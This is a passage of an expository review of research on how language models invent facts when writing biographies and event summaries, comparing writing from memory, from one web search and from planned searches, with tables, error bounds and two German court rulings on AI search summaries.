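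These results fit the idea that models make up facts when a text calls for more than they have stored. But Zhao and colleagues could not observe which facts GPT-4o had stored, so it may have had the later ones and recalled them less reliably. They tested mainly this one model and told it how many words to write. A model free to stop when it was running out of stored facts might have kept its precision.

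## Writing from memory alone

If missing context causes hallucination, hallucination should be worst in direct generation, where the model has only a name and an instruction. Godbole and colleagues used the prompt "Write a fluent, clear paragraph about {entity}", which doesn't tell the model what to do if it has no information about the entity.

They ran it on two models from Google's PaLM 2 family, the smaller text-bison-001 and the larger text-unicorn-001. Scores are percentages:

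| Subjects | Strict, bison | Strict, unicorn | Micro, bison | Micro, unicorn | Words, bison | Words, unicorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older events | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.7 | 23.7 | 89 | 136 |
| People with Wikipedia pages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 97 | 115 |
| Researchers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 81 | 99 |
| News events | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 89 | 121 |

Like the macro scores, the micro scores are much lower for the researchers and the news events than for the subjects with Wikipedia pages. For text-unicorn-001, the checker found support for nearly one in four sentences about the older events, but only one in thirteen about the researchers.

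Godbole and colleagues write that the strict score is always zero without retrieval, but their results include 1.00% for the older events and 1.92% for the news events. Over three runs, that is about seven fully supported summaries out of 699 and three out of 156. The correction changes little, because strict scores can hardly distinguish between models at this level. If each of six sentences independently had a 24% chance of being supported, the whole text would pass about once in 5,000 attempts.

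The larger model had the higher micro score on every list. Godbole and colleagues suggest that it may have more parametric knowledge, but knowledge of the events can't explain its lead on the news list, because those events began after both models had finished training. Even without having read about a recent event, a model can get some facts about it right, such as which sport a tournament is for.

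### Unsupported sentences that may be true

The checker found no support for 92% of what text-unicorn-001 wrote about researchers, but it had only the snippets from one search on each name, so some of the unsupported sentences may have been true. The published scores don't show how many were. When Godbole and colleagues checked the summaries written from one search against wider evidence, the scores changed little, but the model had largely copied those summaries from the snippets, so the snippets were already likely to support them. They report no such check for the texts written from memory. On people from the same list, the two PaLM 2 models scored 16% and 20%, far below the 42.5% and 58.3% of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, whose claims Min and colleagues checked against whole Wikipedia articles. The limited evidence may account for only part of this gap, because the models differ and a whole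 sentence is harder to support than a single claim.

The differences between the lists are also uncertain. If a search returns less about a committee member than about a footballer, more of the true sentences about the committee member will fail the check. *LLMpedia* (2026) checked encyclopedia articles that a language model wrote from memory, and found no usable web page for 28% of the subjects in one group. Some of the drop from 20% for people with Wikipedia pages to 8% for researchers is probably real, though it is hard to say how much. Min and colleagues found that support was lower for less famous people even when every subject had a Wikipedia article.

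### Guessing at birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation of why models invent details. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, because nothing else about a person reveals it. A model that hasn't seen it in training can only guess. Einstein's birthday appears many times in training text, some people's appear once, perhaps in an obituary, and most people's don't appear at all.

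A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear only once in a sample of text to estimate how many are missing. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the sample are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then roughly 20% of the birthday mentions in further text will be of birthdays the sample lacks. A model trained to imitate the sample will give birthdays for those people about as often as the further text does, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

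Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that are the only ones to answer their question. N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to its more likely answers and the share of the training text that those answers make up.

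The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If s is 20% and there are a billion examples, the second and third terms subtract about half a percentage point each, which leaves an error rate of at least 19% minus δ. With a million examples, the third term grows to 12 percentage points and the bound falls to about 8% minus δ.

Ordinary training keeps the calibration gap δ small, because closing the gap lowers the training loss. The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a badly calibrated model could avoid errors, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a database and replied "I don't know" when it found none.

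Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts that appear only once in the training data affects hallucination. They used 10,000 invented biographies, each with seven details such as a birth date, a college and an employer, and varied that share from 15.5% to 99.8%. Small language models produced fewer false details when the share was lower.

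Miao and Kearns also miscalibrated the models on purpose by repeating a few training examples several times. In the smallest model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. The strength of the relationship varied with the model and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide rather than a formula for predicting hallucination rates.

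The argument explains a good part of the pattern in the PaLM 2 scores. Facts about a conference organiser probably appear in training text once or never, and reports of an event in August 2023 can't have appeared at all. But the argument fits some parts of a biography better than others. The original proof, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. According to *Innovation* (2026), a weaker version lets the odds differ, but only by a limited factor. Birthdays come close to meeting this condition, but nationalities don't, because a name alone makes some of them much more likely than others, and a model can often guess right. The argument also explains little about facts that appear many times in a model's training text, as Lorrie Moore's degree from Cornell may have in Falcon's.

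The bound applies only to base models, and the PaLM 2 models were trained further to follow instructions. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after such training because developers tune them to do well on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and giving one point for a right answer and minus nine for a wrong one. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

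Recent models still guess when they have to supply arbitrary details. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models declined in only 1.7% of 24,518 responses. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35% of their references, compared with about 55% for all 26 models.

### Familiar names and missing facts

A model could avoid many fabrications if it had an internal signal for when it had no facts about a person. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

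They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, and found one signal that was active almost exclusively for known subjects and another for unknown subjects. Both worked across all four categories. The "known" signal responded to "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" signal to "Michael Joordan". The "unknown" signal was also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, so it seems to respond to recent subjects as well as obscure ones.

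When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" signal, the smaller Gemma 2 model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger model.

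Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). Signals that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and signals for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku declined. When they strengthened the signals for a known answer, it named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess.

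This mechanism can go wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, but for the better-known Andrej Karpathy it named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. In Karpathy's case, the signals for a familiar name were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such cases as misfires, in which recognising the name switches off the default refusal and the model makes up a plausible answer.

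This kind of misfire would explain Falcon's biography of Moore better than the birthday argument does. Falcon had learned a lot about her, so any signal for a familiar name would have been strong, but it would not have indicated that Falcon hadn't learned about her master's degree.

The PaLM 2 scores fit this explanation less well. If these signals worked as they do in Haiku, the models should have declined to write about many of the researchers and invented the most about people they half recognised. Godbole and colleagues don't report refusals, and the checker would probably count "I have no information about this person" as an unsupported sentence. But text-unicorn-001's texts about researchers averaged 99 words, which suggests that it usually wrote the paragraph instead of declining.

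Unlike the answer to a single question, a biography contains dozens of claims. The model can recall some of them but not others, and a signal tied to the name can't separate the two. Ferrando and colleagues found another signal, related to uncertainty about the answer, in an earlier Gemma chat model. Given one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, this signal ranked them in the right order 73% of the time. That is better than chance, but the signal would still miss many errors in a biography.

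Evidence about the models' internal workings is partial. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Strengthening the signals for an unknown name was not enough to make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the model must also affect whether it declines.

### Invented names and long answers

Bang and colleagues tested how models respond when asked about things that don't exist. They invented 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by recombining words from real names, and had language models make up 1,950 businesses, events and products. They then asked 13 models to describe these things and counted a failure whenever an answer treated one as real. The failure rate ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for the much smaller Mistral 7B. GPT-4o failed 42% of the time.

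GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names, but only 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products. A recombined name such as "Penapis lusitanica" looks like a real species and contains real parts, which may be enough to trigger the signals for a familiar name. The two sets also cover different categories, so the form of the name may not be the only reason for the difference. None of the invented names were names of people.

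Llama had a low failure rate, but it also declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and got fewer questions right. On short questions with answers in Wikipedia, Llama declined 57% of the time and got 32% of all the questions right, while GPT-4o declined 4% of the time and got 53% right. When the models answered, Llama was wrong 27% of the time and GPT-4o 45%.

Most models made more errors about obscure pages, but Llama's error rate when it answered stayed fairly constant. Models therefore do not necessarily make up facts they are missing or have learned only weakly. A model that declines often enough can answer nearly as reliably about obscure subjects as about others, though it will also withhold facts it could have supplied.

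To test long answers, Bang and colleagues wrote 250 prompts that called for at least a paragraph. They took the prompts from the more prominent half of their Wikipedia pages, which the models had very probably seen in training. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 13 models, at only 71%, and Mistral Nemo had the lowest, at 38%. A lack of training text can't explain most of these errors, so the models must have failed to retain or recall what was on the pages.

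The checker may have wrongly marked some correct claims as errors. It searched only Wikipedia, and its verdicts matched human annotators' in 77% of cases. GPT-4o scored 94.5% on the 100-word biographies that Zhao and colleagues also checked with Google. The prompts and lengths differed, but searching only Wikipedia probably explains part of the gap.

### A researcher checks his own biography

Martin Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, avoided the problem of incomplete sources in *MonperrusBench* by checking biographies of himself. He sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the incorrect facts in the answer. His abstract mentions 29 models, but the full ranking lists 33, which he queried between April 2025 and February 2026. He found no errors in 13 of the biographies, including those by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine errors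 and gpt-oss-20b at least ten.

The invented details were plausible for an academic. Three models credited Monperrus with an award from the European Research Council, and Grok 4 added best-paper prizes. Others moved his doctorate from Rennes to Lille or Bordeaux, or dated it to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. His postdoctoral post was placed at McGill or Gothenburg instead of Darmstadt. Grok 4 also gave him an interest in photography. A checker that relied on web pages would probably have marked the photography as unsupported, but Monperrus could mark it as false. He calls his own knowledge perfect ground truth, which is a little strong, because people can be wrong about their own lives, as Moore was when she wrongly told an audience that she had never won a book award.

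Some of the error-free models may have avoided errors by writing very little. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest answer and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, eight times as long, and made the most. Monperrus lists six of the 13 error-free models among those that used phrases such as "I don't have". He didn't count correct facts, so the ranking doesn't distinguish a full and accurate biography from a nearly empty one.

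Some models wrote about a little-known person without inventing anything, while others released in 2025 still made up prizes. Testing one subject is not enough to estimate how often either happens. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none, but they might have ranked differently on another subject.

If a model writes an error-free biography with probability q, one success shows only that q is at least 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Error-free biographies of 106 randomly chosen people, as many as are on the researcher list, would show that q is at least 97% at the same confidence level. Monperrus also has no known namesakes, so his biography doesn't show how often models confuse people who share a name.

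## Writing from one web search

The simplest way to supply missing facts is to look up the subject before writing. In single-search generation, the prompt contains the titles and snippets from one web search on the subject's name, followed by the instruction. The model doesn't open the pages, so it has only the few lines the search engine returns for each. Godbole and colleagues added "using only facts in the given text" to the instruction they had used for writing from memory, so both the instruction and the context changed.

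### Scores after one search

The table gives the micro score, the supported share of all sentences (in per cent), with the normal number of search results and with twice as many:

| Subjects | Bison, one search | Bison, doubled results | Unicorn, one search | Unicorn, doubled results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older events | 90.4 | 91.1 | 88.5 | 86.0 |
| People with Wikipedia pages | 83.1 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 84.0 |
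| Researchers | 84.7 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 86.0 |
| News events | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 85.8 |

One search raised text-unicorn-001's score on texts about researchers from 8% to 87%. When the model wrote from memory, its scores on the four lists ranged from 8% to 24%, but after a search they were within about one percentage point of each other.

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the scoring method also partly explains why the scores are even. The checker judges the text against the same snippets the model was given, so the score after a search mainly measures how closely the text follows them, which is no harder when the subject is a conference organiser than when it is a footballer.

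The texts followed the snippets very closely. Between 74% and 86% of their word pairs appeared in the snippets, compared with 16% to 33% for texts written from memory. Godbole and colleagues describe the models as copying facts from the snippets and joining them together, as they were instructed to do.

Even so, between 25% and 39% of the texts contained at least one unsupported sentence. Some of these sentences may add true information from the model's memory or combine two search snippets, and the scores don't distinguish them from invented ones.

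Doubling the search results raised the micro score in only three of the eight cases, all with the smaller model, even though more snippets can contain more of the facts. The larger model's score fell on every list, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Changes this small could be chance on any one list, but they give no sign that the larger model needed more search results.

The larger model may have used the extra snippets to write more. Its biographies of people with Wikipedia pages grew from 87 words to 110, while the smaller model's stayed at about 87. If average sentence length stayed the same, the supported text in the larger model's biographies grew from about 76 words to 93, and the unsupported text from 11 to 18. Greater length can't fully explain the result, because the larger model's summaries of older events grew by only two words and still lost 2.5 points. Later results for the same query may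 also be less relevant, and Godbole and colleagues cite earlier work in which irrelevant results made a model's answers worse.

Godbole and colleagues also tried Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the people with Wikipedia pages. Doubling the number of search results raised its micro score from 71% to 77%, and the share of fully supported biographies from 12% to 20%. With the normal number of results, it wrote about twice as much as the Google models, and only 48% of its word pairs came from the snippets. Search engines return different results over time, so they warn against comparing these scores directly with the others. The gap is still large enough to suggest that much of the Google models' high support came from copying.

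### GPT-5 with and without browsing

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a newer comparison, in which OpenAI's models answered the biography prompts from *FActScore* with and without a browsing tool. An older model, o3, then listed the relevant claims in each biography and used its own browsing tool to check them in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. A model with a browsing tool can choose its own queries and search more than once, so this setting gives it more help than a single search would.

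The table combines the shares of wrong claims that OpenAI reported without browsing and those that OpenAI reported with it, in per cent:

| Model | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 37.7 | 5.1 |

Browsing reduced every model's error rate by 73% to 86%, but the choice of model mattered at least as much. The error rate of o3 was 6.5 times that of gpt-5-thinking without browsing and 5.7 times with it. Even without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors than o3 did with it.

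Greater knowledge doesn't seem to be the reason. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right without the web and o3 got 54%. The two smaller models differ more clearly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and left about half unanswered. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, so it guessed at nearly everything it didn't know. When it wrote biographies from memory, its error rate was ten times as high.

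If SimpleQA is a fair guide to what these models know about people, a model that lacks a fact makes one up mainly when it doesn't omit the detail. However, OpenAI reports error rates without the number of claims per biography, so the GPT-5 models may have written shorter or vaguer biographies. Everyone in the *FActScore* set also has a Wikipedia page, which makes them easy to look up. Browsing might help less with someone whose only web page is a staff profile.

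A later system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), no longer reports results on biographies and doesn't compare browsing on with browsing off. OpenAI now uses three sets of deliberately difficult prompts: factual questions from ChatGPT conversations, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. On all three, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. These results can't show how much of the improvement came from search.

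### Errors when the facts are in the context

Search had looked less useful in 2024, when Zhao and colleagues tested 15 models on about 7,900 subjects from real chatbot conversations. Of these, 52% had no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked each model for a paragraph about each subject, split the answers into claims, and checked the claims against web pages they had collected beforehand.

Four of the models searched the web before answering: Cohere's Command R and Command R+, and Perplexity's Sonar-Small and Sonar-Large. Zhao and colleagues ran these four again with search switched off and measured the share of subjects for which every claim had support. Three of the models did worse without search, but Sonar-Large did better. Perplexity had built Sonar-Large on Llama 3 70B, which did better without search than Sonar-Large did with it.

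Length may explain part of this. With search, Sonar-Large made about 41 claims per text, of which 85% had support, while Llama 3 70B made about 30, of which 87% had support. Sonar-Large therefore made roughly 35 supported and 6 unsupported claims per text, compared with 26 and 4 for Llama 3 70B. The additional claims gave Sonar-Large's texts more chances to fail a strict score.

The causes of the errors fit the hypothesis less well. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported claims that the two Command models made with search. In 44% of the cases, the search returned the right information and the model failed to follow it. For example, one page said that the creator of libGDX, a toolkit for building games, began work in 2009 on a framework called AFX, and the model wrote that libGDX itself dated from 2009. Irrelevant search results accounted for only 4% of the cases.

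Another 18% of the cases came from pages that contradict each other, such as two that give different job titles for the same Microsoft researcher. In 28%, the checker was wrong and the claim was fine. Misused facts caused about ten times as many errors as failed searches in this sample, though it covers only 50 subjects and two models that are now old.

Newer models with search still make many errors on harder material. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and tested models on a sample of them, with two follow-up questions each. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as described or didn't support it. In programming, a whole answer counted if it used a package or function that doesn't exist. The rates, in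 per cent, were:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

These rates are far above the 1% for gpt-5-thinking's biographies, but the tasks are hardly comparable. Fan and colleagues chose questions about little-known details, and their judge required a real source as well as a supported claim. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal questions, as did Opus on programming. Both differences are less than 1.5 standard errors, even if every claim or answer is treated as independent, so they may be due to chance.

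For the research questions, Fan and colleagues measured invented references and invented content separately. Search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Opus. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Opus. In one case, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA to support the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper says the answers should not change over time.

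Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model could therefore find the right paper's title without seeing the details it was about to describe. Errors made this way fit the missing-context explanation better than the Command models' errors do.

A longer context can also introduce errors. In the three domains that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. The context then included the model's own earlier mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later.

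### Two people with one name

A search on a name can return accurate facts about the wrong person. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model five Wikipedia passages and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that Hanley was an Olympic swimmer, born in 1936, who died at Stanford University Hospital in December 1970. The swimmer lived until 2022. The man who died in 1970 was an American football coach with the same name.

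The model merged two people named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a coach, into one biography, even though the passages' titles identified each of them. More context would not have prevented this error. Each claim is true of one Dick Hanley or the other, so the biography scores 100% on *FActScore*.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, checks the claims about each person together. It splits the text into claims as before, then groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. For each group, it finds the one Wikipedia page that fits best and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. If a text makes A claims in all,

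D-FActScore = (1/A) × Σ (claims in group i that page i supports)

where the sum runs over the groups. Chiang and Lee list six claims from the Hanley biography: his date of birth, his nationality, two claims about swimming, and the date and place of his death. Nothing in the text suggests two people, so all six form one group, and the swimmer's page fits it best. That page supports four of them, and the score falls from 100% to 67%.

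To see how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee took 500 shared names from Wikipedia. Human annotators scored 100 texts from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | Distinct biographies per text | Real people per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's texts almost always read like the life of one person, but they drew on 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually wrote clearly separate biographies. Llama beat Tulu on *FActScore* because it copied more of its sentences from the passages, which protects against invented facts. It scored lower than Tulu on D-FActScore because it was worse at telling people apart, a problem that copying doesn't prevent.

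The same weakness affects the single-search scores of Godbole and colleagues, whose checker accepts a sentence if any snippet supports it. If a search for a committee member returns pages about two researchers with the same name, a biography that merges them can get a perfect score. They don't report how often this happened. The identifying words in brackets reduce the risk, but a search engine may still return pages about other people with the same name.

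### Two German rulings on AI summaries

Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled on a similar confusion between companies on 28 May. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publisher's name. The AI Overview for that search described the publisher as known for dubious practices and linked it and a subsidiary to other firms with which they had no connection. The law firm's warning cited in the overview was about a different business and mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary. Later versions of the overview warned users not to confuse the companies.

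Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, and that users could check the links. The court disagreed, mainly because the overview contained statements that appeared in none of the linked pages. It treated these as Google's own and ordered the company to stop making most of them. It held that whoever makes a statement is generally not freed from liability just because a reader could disprove it with further research. Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court's theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

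The court also thought that Google could check an overview against the pages it was based on, which is a test of attribution. That test should have caught this error, because the cited article never names the publishers. It would not have caught the error about Dick Hanley, where every claim had a supporting page.

Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not final when Richard Connor reported on it for Deutsche Welle. Four days after the Munich judgment, Berlin Regional Court II took a different view, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It held that users understand AI search summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not false allegations about a company, so the two decisions don't directly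 contradict each other.

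## Planning the searches before writing

Doubling the results of a single search lowered the larger Google model's micro scores on every list, perhaps because extra results for the same name mostly repeat the same facts. Planned retrieval instead uses searches for particular details. A human biographer of Lorrie Moore might similarly read a few pages about her, decide what the biography should cover, and then look up where she studied and when she won each prize.

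### From a name to a list of questions

Godbole and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. A program searches the web for the subject's name.
2. The language model reads the resulting titles and snippets and writes an outline, with instructions for each paragraph.
3. For each paragraph separately, the model reads the snippets again and lists the questions it would want answered before writing that paragraph.
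4. The program searches the web for each question.
5. The model writes the text.

The models had no special training for these steps, only a written instruction for each. The first search comes before the outline because an outline based on the name alone would probably be generic. The outline prompt allows only facts and dates that the search results support. For each paragraph, the model must also list what to leave out because another paragraph covers it.

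Mistral 7B wrote one of the published outlines, for a biography of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo. In this outline, the opening paragraph should give his full name, nationality, sport, nickname, home town and year of birth, but no information about Cristiano Ronaldo, another famous athlete with a similar name. The next paragraph should cover his honours, such as the 2002 World Cup and his award as its top scorer, without listing his clubs. A later paragraph should cover his years at European clubs and leave out his private life.

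The model then turns each paragraph's instructions into questions. For example, it might write "In which city was the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo born?" for the opening paragraph and "Which European clubs did the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo play for?" for the paragraph on clubs. The prompt requires every question to make sense on its own, because the search engine receives nothing else. "Which clubs did he play for?" would be useless, and "Which clubs did Ronaldo play for?" would probably return many results about Cristiano Ronaldo.

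The note about Cristiano Ronaldo could prevent the kind of mix-up that merged the two Dick Hanleys. But the published prompts for the last step don't include the outline, so the note can help only by making the questions more specific. If a search still returns a page about Cristiano, the final prompt has no instruction to ignore it.

Outlines can also contain mistakes. Ronaldo's outline places the 2002 World Cup early in his career, which ran from 1993 to 2011. The outline for the pharaoh Ramesses IV calls him the second son of Ramesses III, then mentions the deaths of his four older brothers. The search results may have contained this contradiction, or Mistral may have introduced it. Either way, the damage is limited because the outline only determines which questions the model writes. A bad outline may waste searches, but it doesn't directly give the model false facts to use when writing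 the text.

### Two ways of passing on the results

In version A, the program pastes the new search results into the context and gives the model the same instruction as in single-search generation. The two methods differ only in which snippets the model receives and how many.

Version B adds a second model that answers questions by picking out a short passage from the search results. It gives each answer a confidence score, and the program keeps the answers above a threshold. If no answer to a question reaches the threshold, the program keeps the question and puts "Not enough information. Skip this question." in place of an answer. The writing model then receives the questions and answers, with an instruction to use only the facts in them.

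An illustrative list for Ronaldo might pair a question about his birthplace with "Rio de Janeiro" and one about his first European club with "PSV Eindhoven". If the search found nothing about his parents' jobs, the list would include an instruction to skip that question. In version A, the model would have to detect the missing information itself.

The outline is for several paragraphs, but both versions end with an instruction to write a single paragraph, so the outline guides the searches more than it arranges the text.

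### Scores against a single search

The table gives the strict and micro scores in per cent:

| Subjects and model | Strict, single | Strict, A | Strict, B | Micro, single | Micro, A | Micro, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older events, bison | 74.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
| People with Wikipedia pages, bison | 60.9 | 84.8 | 63.4 | 83.1 | 94.2 | 90.7 |
| Researchers, bison | 62.9 | 79.6 | 64.8 | 84.7 | 92.2 | 88.9 |
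| News events, bison | 64.1 | 80.8 | 66.7 | 87.8 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Older events, unicorn | 68.7 | 88.3 | 82.4 | 88.5 | 96.3 | 94.1 |
| People with Wikipedia pages, unicorn | 63.8 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 87.4 | 94.3 | 93.0 |
| Researchers, unicorn | 62.3 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 87.4 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| News events, unicorn | 67.3 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 96.7 | 96.0 |

Version A had a higher strict score than the single search in all eight settings, and version B in seven. Godbole and colleagues claim a better or comparable strict score in only six settings, fewer than their tables show for either version.

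With text-unicorn-001 on the news events, version A cut the share of unsupported sentences from 11.8% to 3.3%. Its strict score was 20 points higher than the single search's. Even if we treat the two methods as having written about different events, the 95% interval for that difference is about 4 to 36 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Version A still had a higher strict score than a single search with doubled results in every setting. With the smaller model, version B had a lower strict score than that search on three of the four lists, although a larger share of its sentences had support on all four lists. The comparison is still unequal, because planned retrieval runs a new search for every question and probably collects far more text. Godbole and colleagues don't report a test in which the single search returns as many results as planned retrieval gathers.

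The texts also followed their sources more closely. On the news events, 83% of text-unicorn-001's word pairs appeared in the sources after a single search, compared with 94% with either version. Part of this increase comes from having more source text to match, since 88% of the word pairs in the single-search summaries appeared in the enlarged set of sources.

### Why version B writes longer texts

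Averaged over the four lists, the lengths in words were:

| Model | Single search | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-bison-001 | 81 | 86 | 118 |
| text-unicorn-001 | 90 | 104 | 130 |

Both versions use the same search results, so the extra length in version B must come from the form of the prompt. A list of answered questions suggests a sentence or part of a sentence for each answer, while a pile of snippets doesn't indicate how much to use. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) describes an interactive tool for writing summaries from a list of question-and-answer pairs, in which people make a summary longer or shorter by changing the number of pairs. If version B works the same way, the length of a biography depends largely on how many questions the model writes and how many of them the search answers.

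Length alone doesn't explain version B's lower strict scores, because its micro score was also slightly below version A's in all eight settings. On the news events, text-unicorn-001's version B summaries averaged 136 words. If supported and unsupported sentences are equally long, about 130 of those words had support and 5 did not, compared with 98 and 3 for version A and 85 and 11 for the single search. By this estimate, version B produced about half as much unsupported text as the single search and about 50% more supported text. A reader who wants a full account might prefer version B to version A, unless they can't tolerate a single unsupported sentence.

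The larger model handled the list of questions better. Its strict score was 3 to 7 points lower with version B than with version A, while the smaller model's was 14 to 21 points lower.

A model could also make a text longer by repeating itself, especially as the questions for each paragraph are written without reference to the others. Godbole and colleagues checked for repetition by counting the share of three-word sequences that were unique within a text. For text-unicorn-001's news summaries, the share was 97% with version A and 98% with a single search. They don't report it for version B, and version A's news summaries were less than five words longer than the single-search ones, so the result is weak evidence about version B.

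### Removing one step at a time

Planned retrieval changes several things at once, and Godbole and colleagues tested three of them separately.

The first ablation removed the second search from version B. The model still wrote an outline and questions, but it had to answer them from the results of the search on the name. With text-bison-001 and the people who have Wikipedia pages, the macro and micro scores fell by about 5 points and the strict score by about 2. The biographies shrank from 134 words to 99. With the same model and people, the full version B had a micro score 7.6 points higher than the single search, so the new results account for roughly two-thirds of the gain. The rest came from presenting the old results as questions and answers.

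Removing the outline hurt performance more. In this variant of version A, text-unicorn-001 wrote its questions directly from the first search results, and the program searched for them as before. The micro score on the news events fell from 96.7% to 84.2%, which was below the 88.2% for a single search and close to the 85.8% for a single search with twice as many results. Extra searches therefore helped only when the model planned what to search for.

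Without the outline, the strict score was 68.6%, about the same as the 67.3% for a single search. But among the summaries with at least one unsupported sentence, an average of 57% of the sentences had support, compared with 70% after a single search.

Godbole and colleagues conclude that an outline makes the questions more useful, but they don't explain how. *InteGround* (2025) offers a possible reason from a related task, finding evidence for a claim. Splitting the claim into smaller facts before searching helped little, probably because the smaller queries contained no new information and returned much the same pages. Expanding the query freely almost always made the results worse. The best method was to have a model propose premises from which the claim would follow, and search for those. Similarly, questions based only on the first snippets may mostly cover what the snippets already mention,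 while an outline adds topics that biographies usually include.

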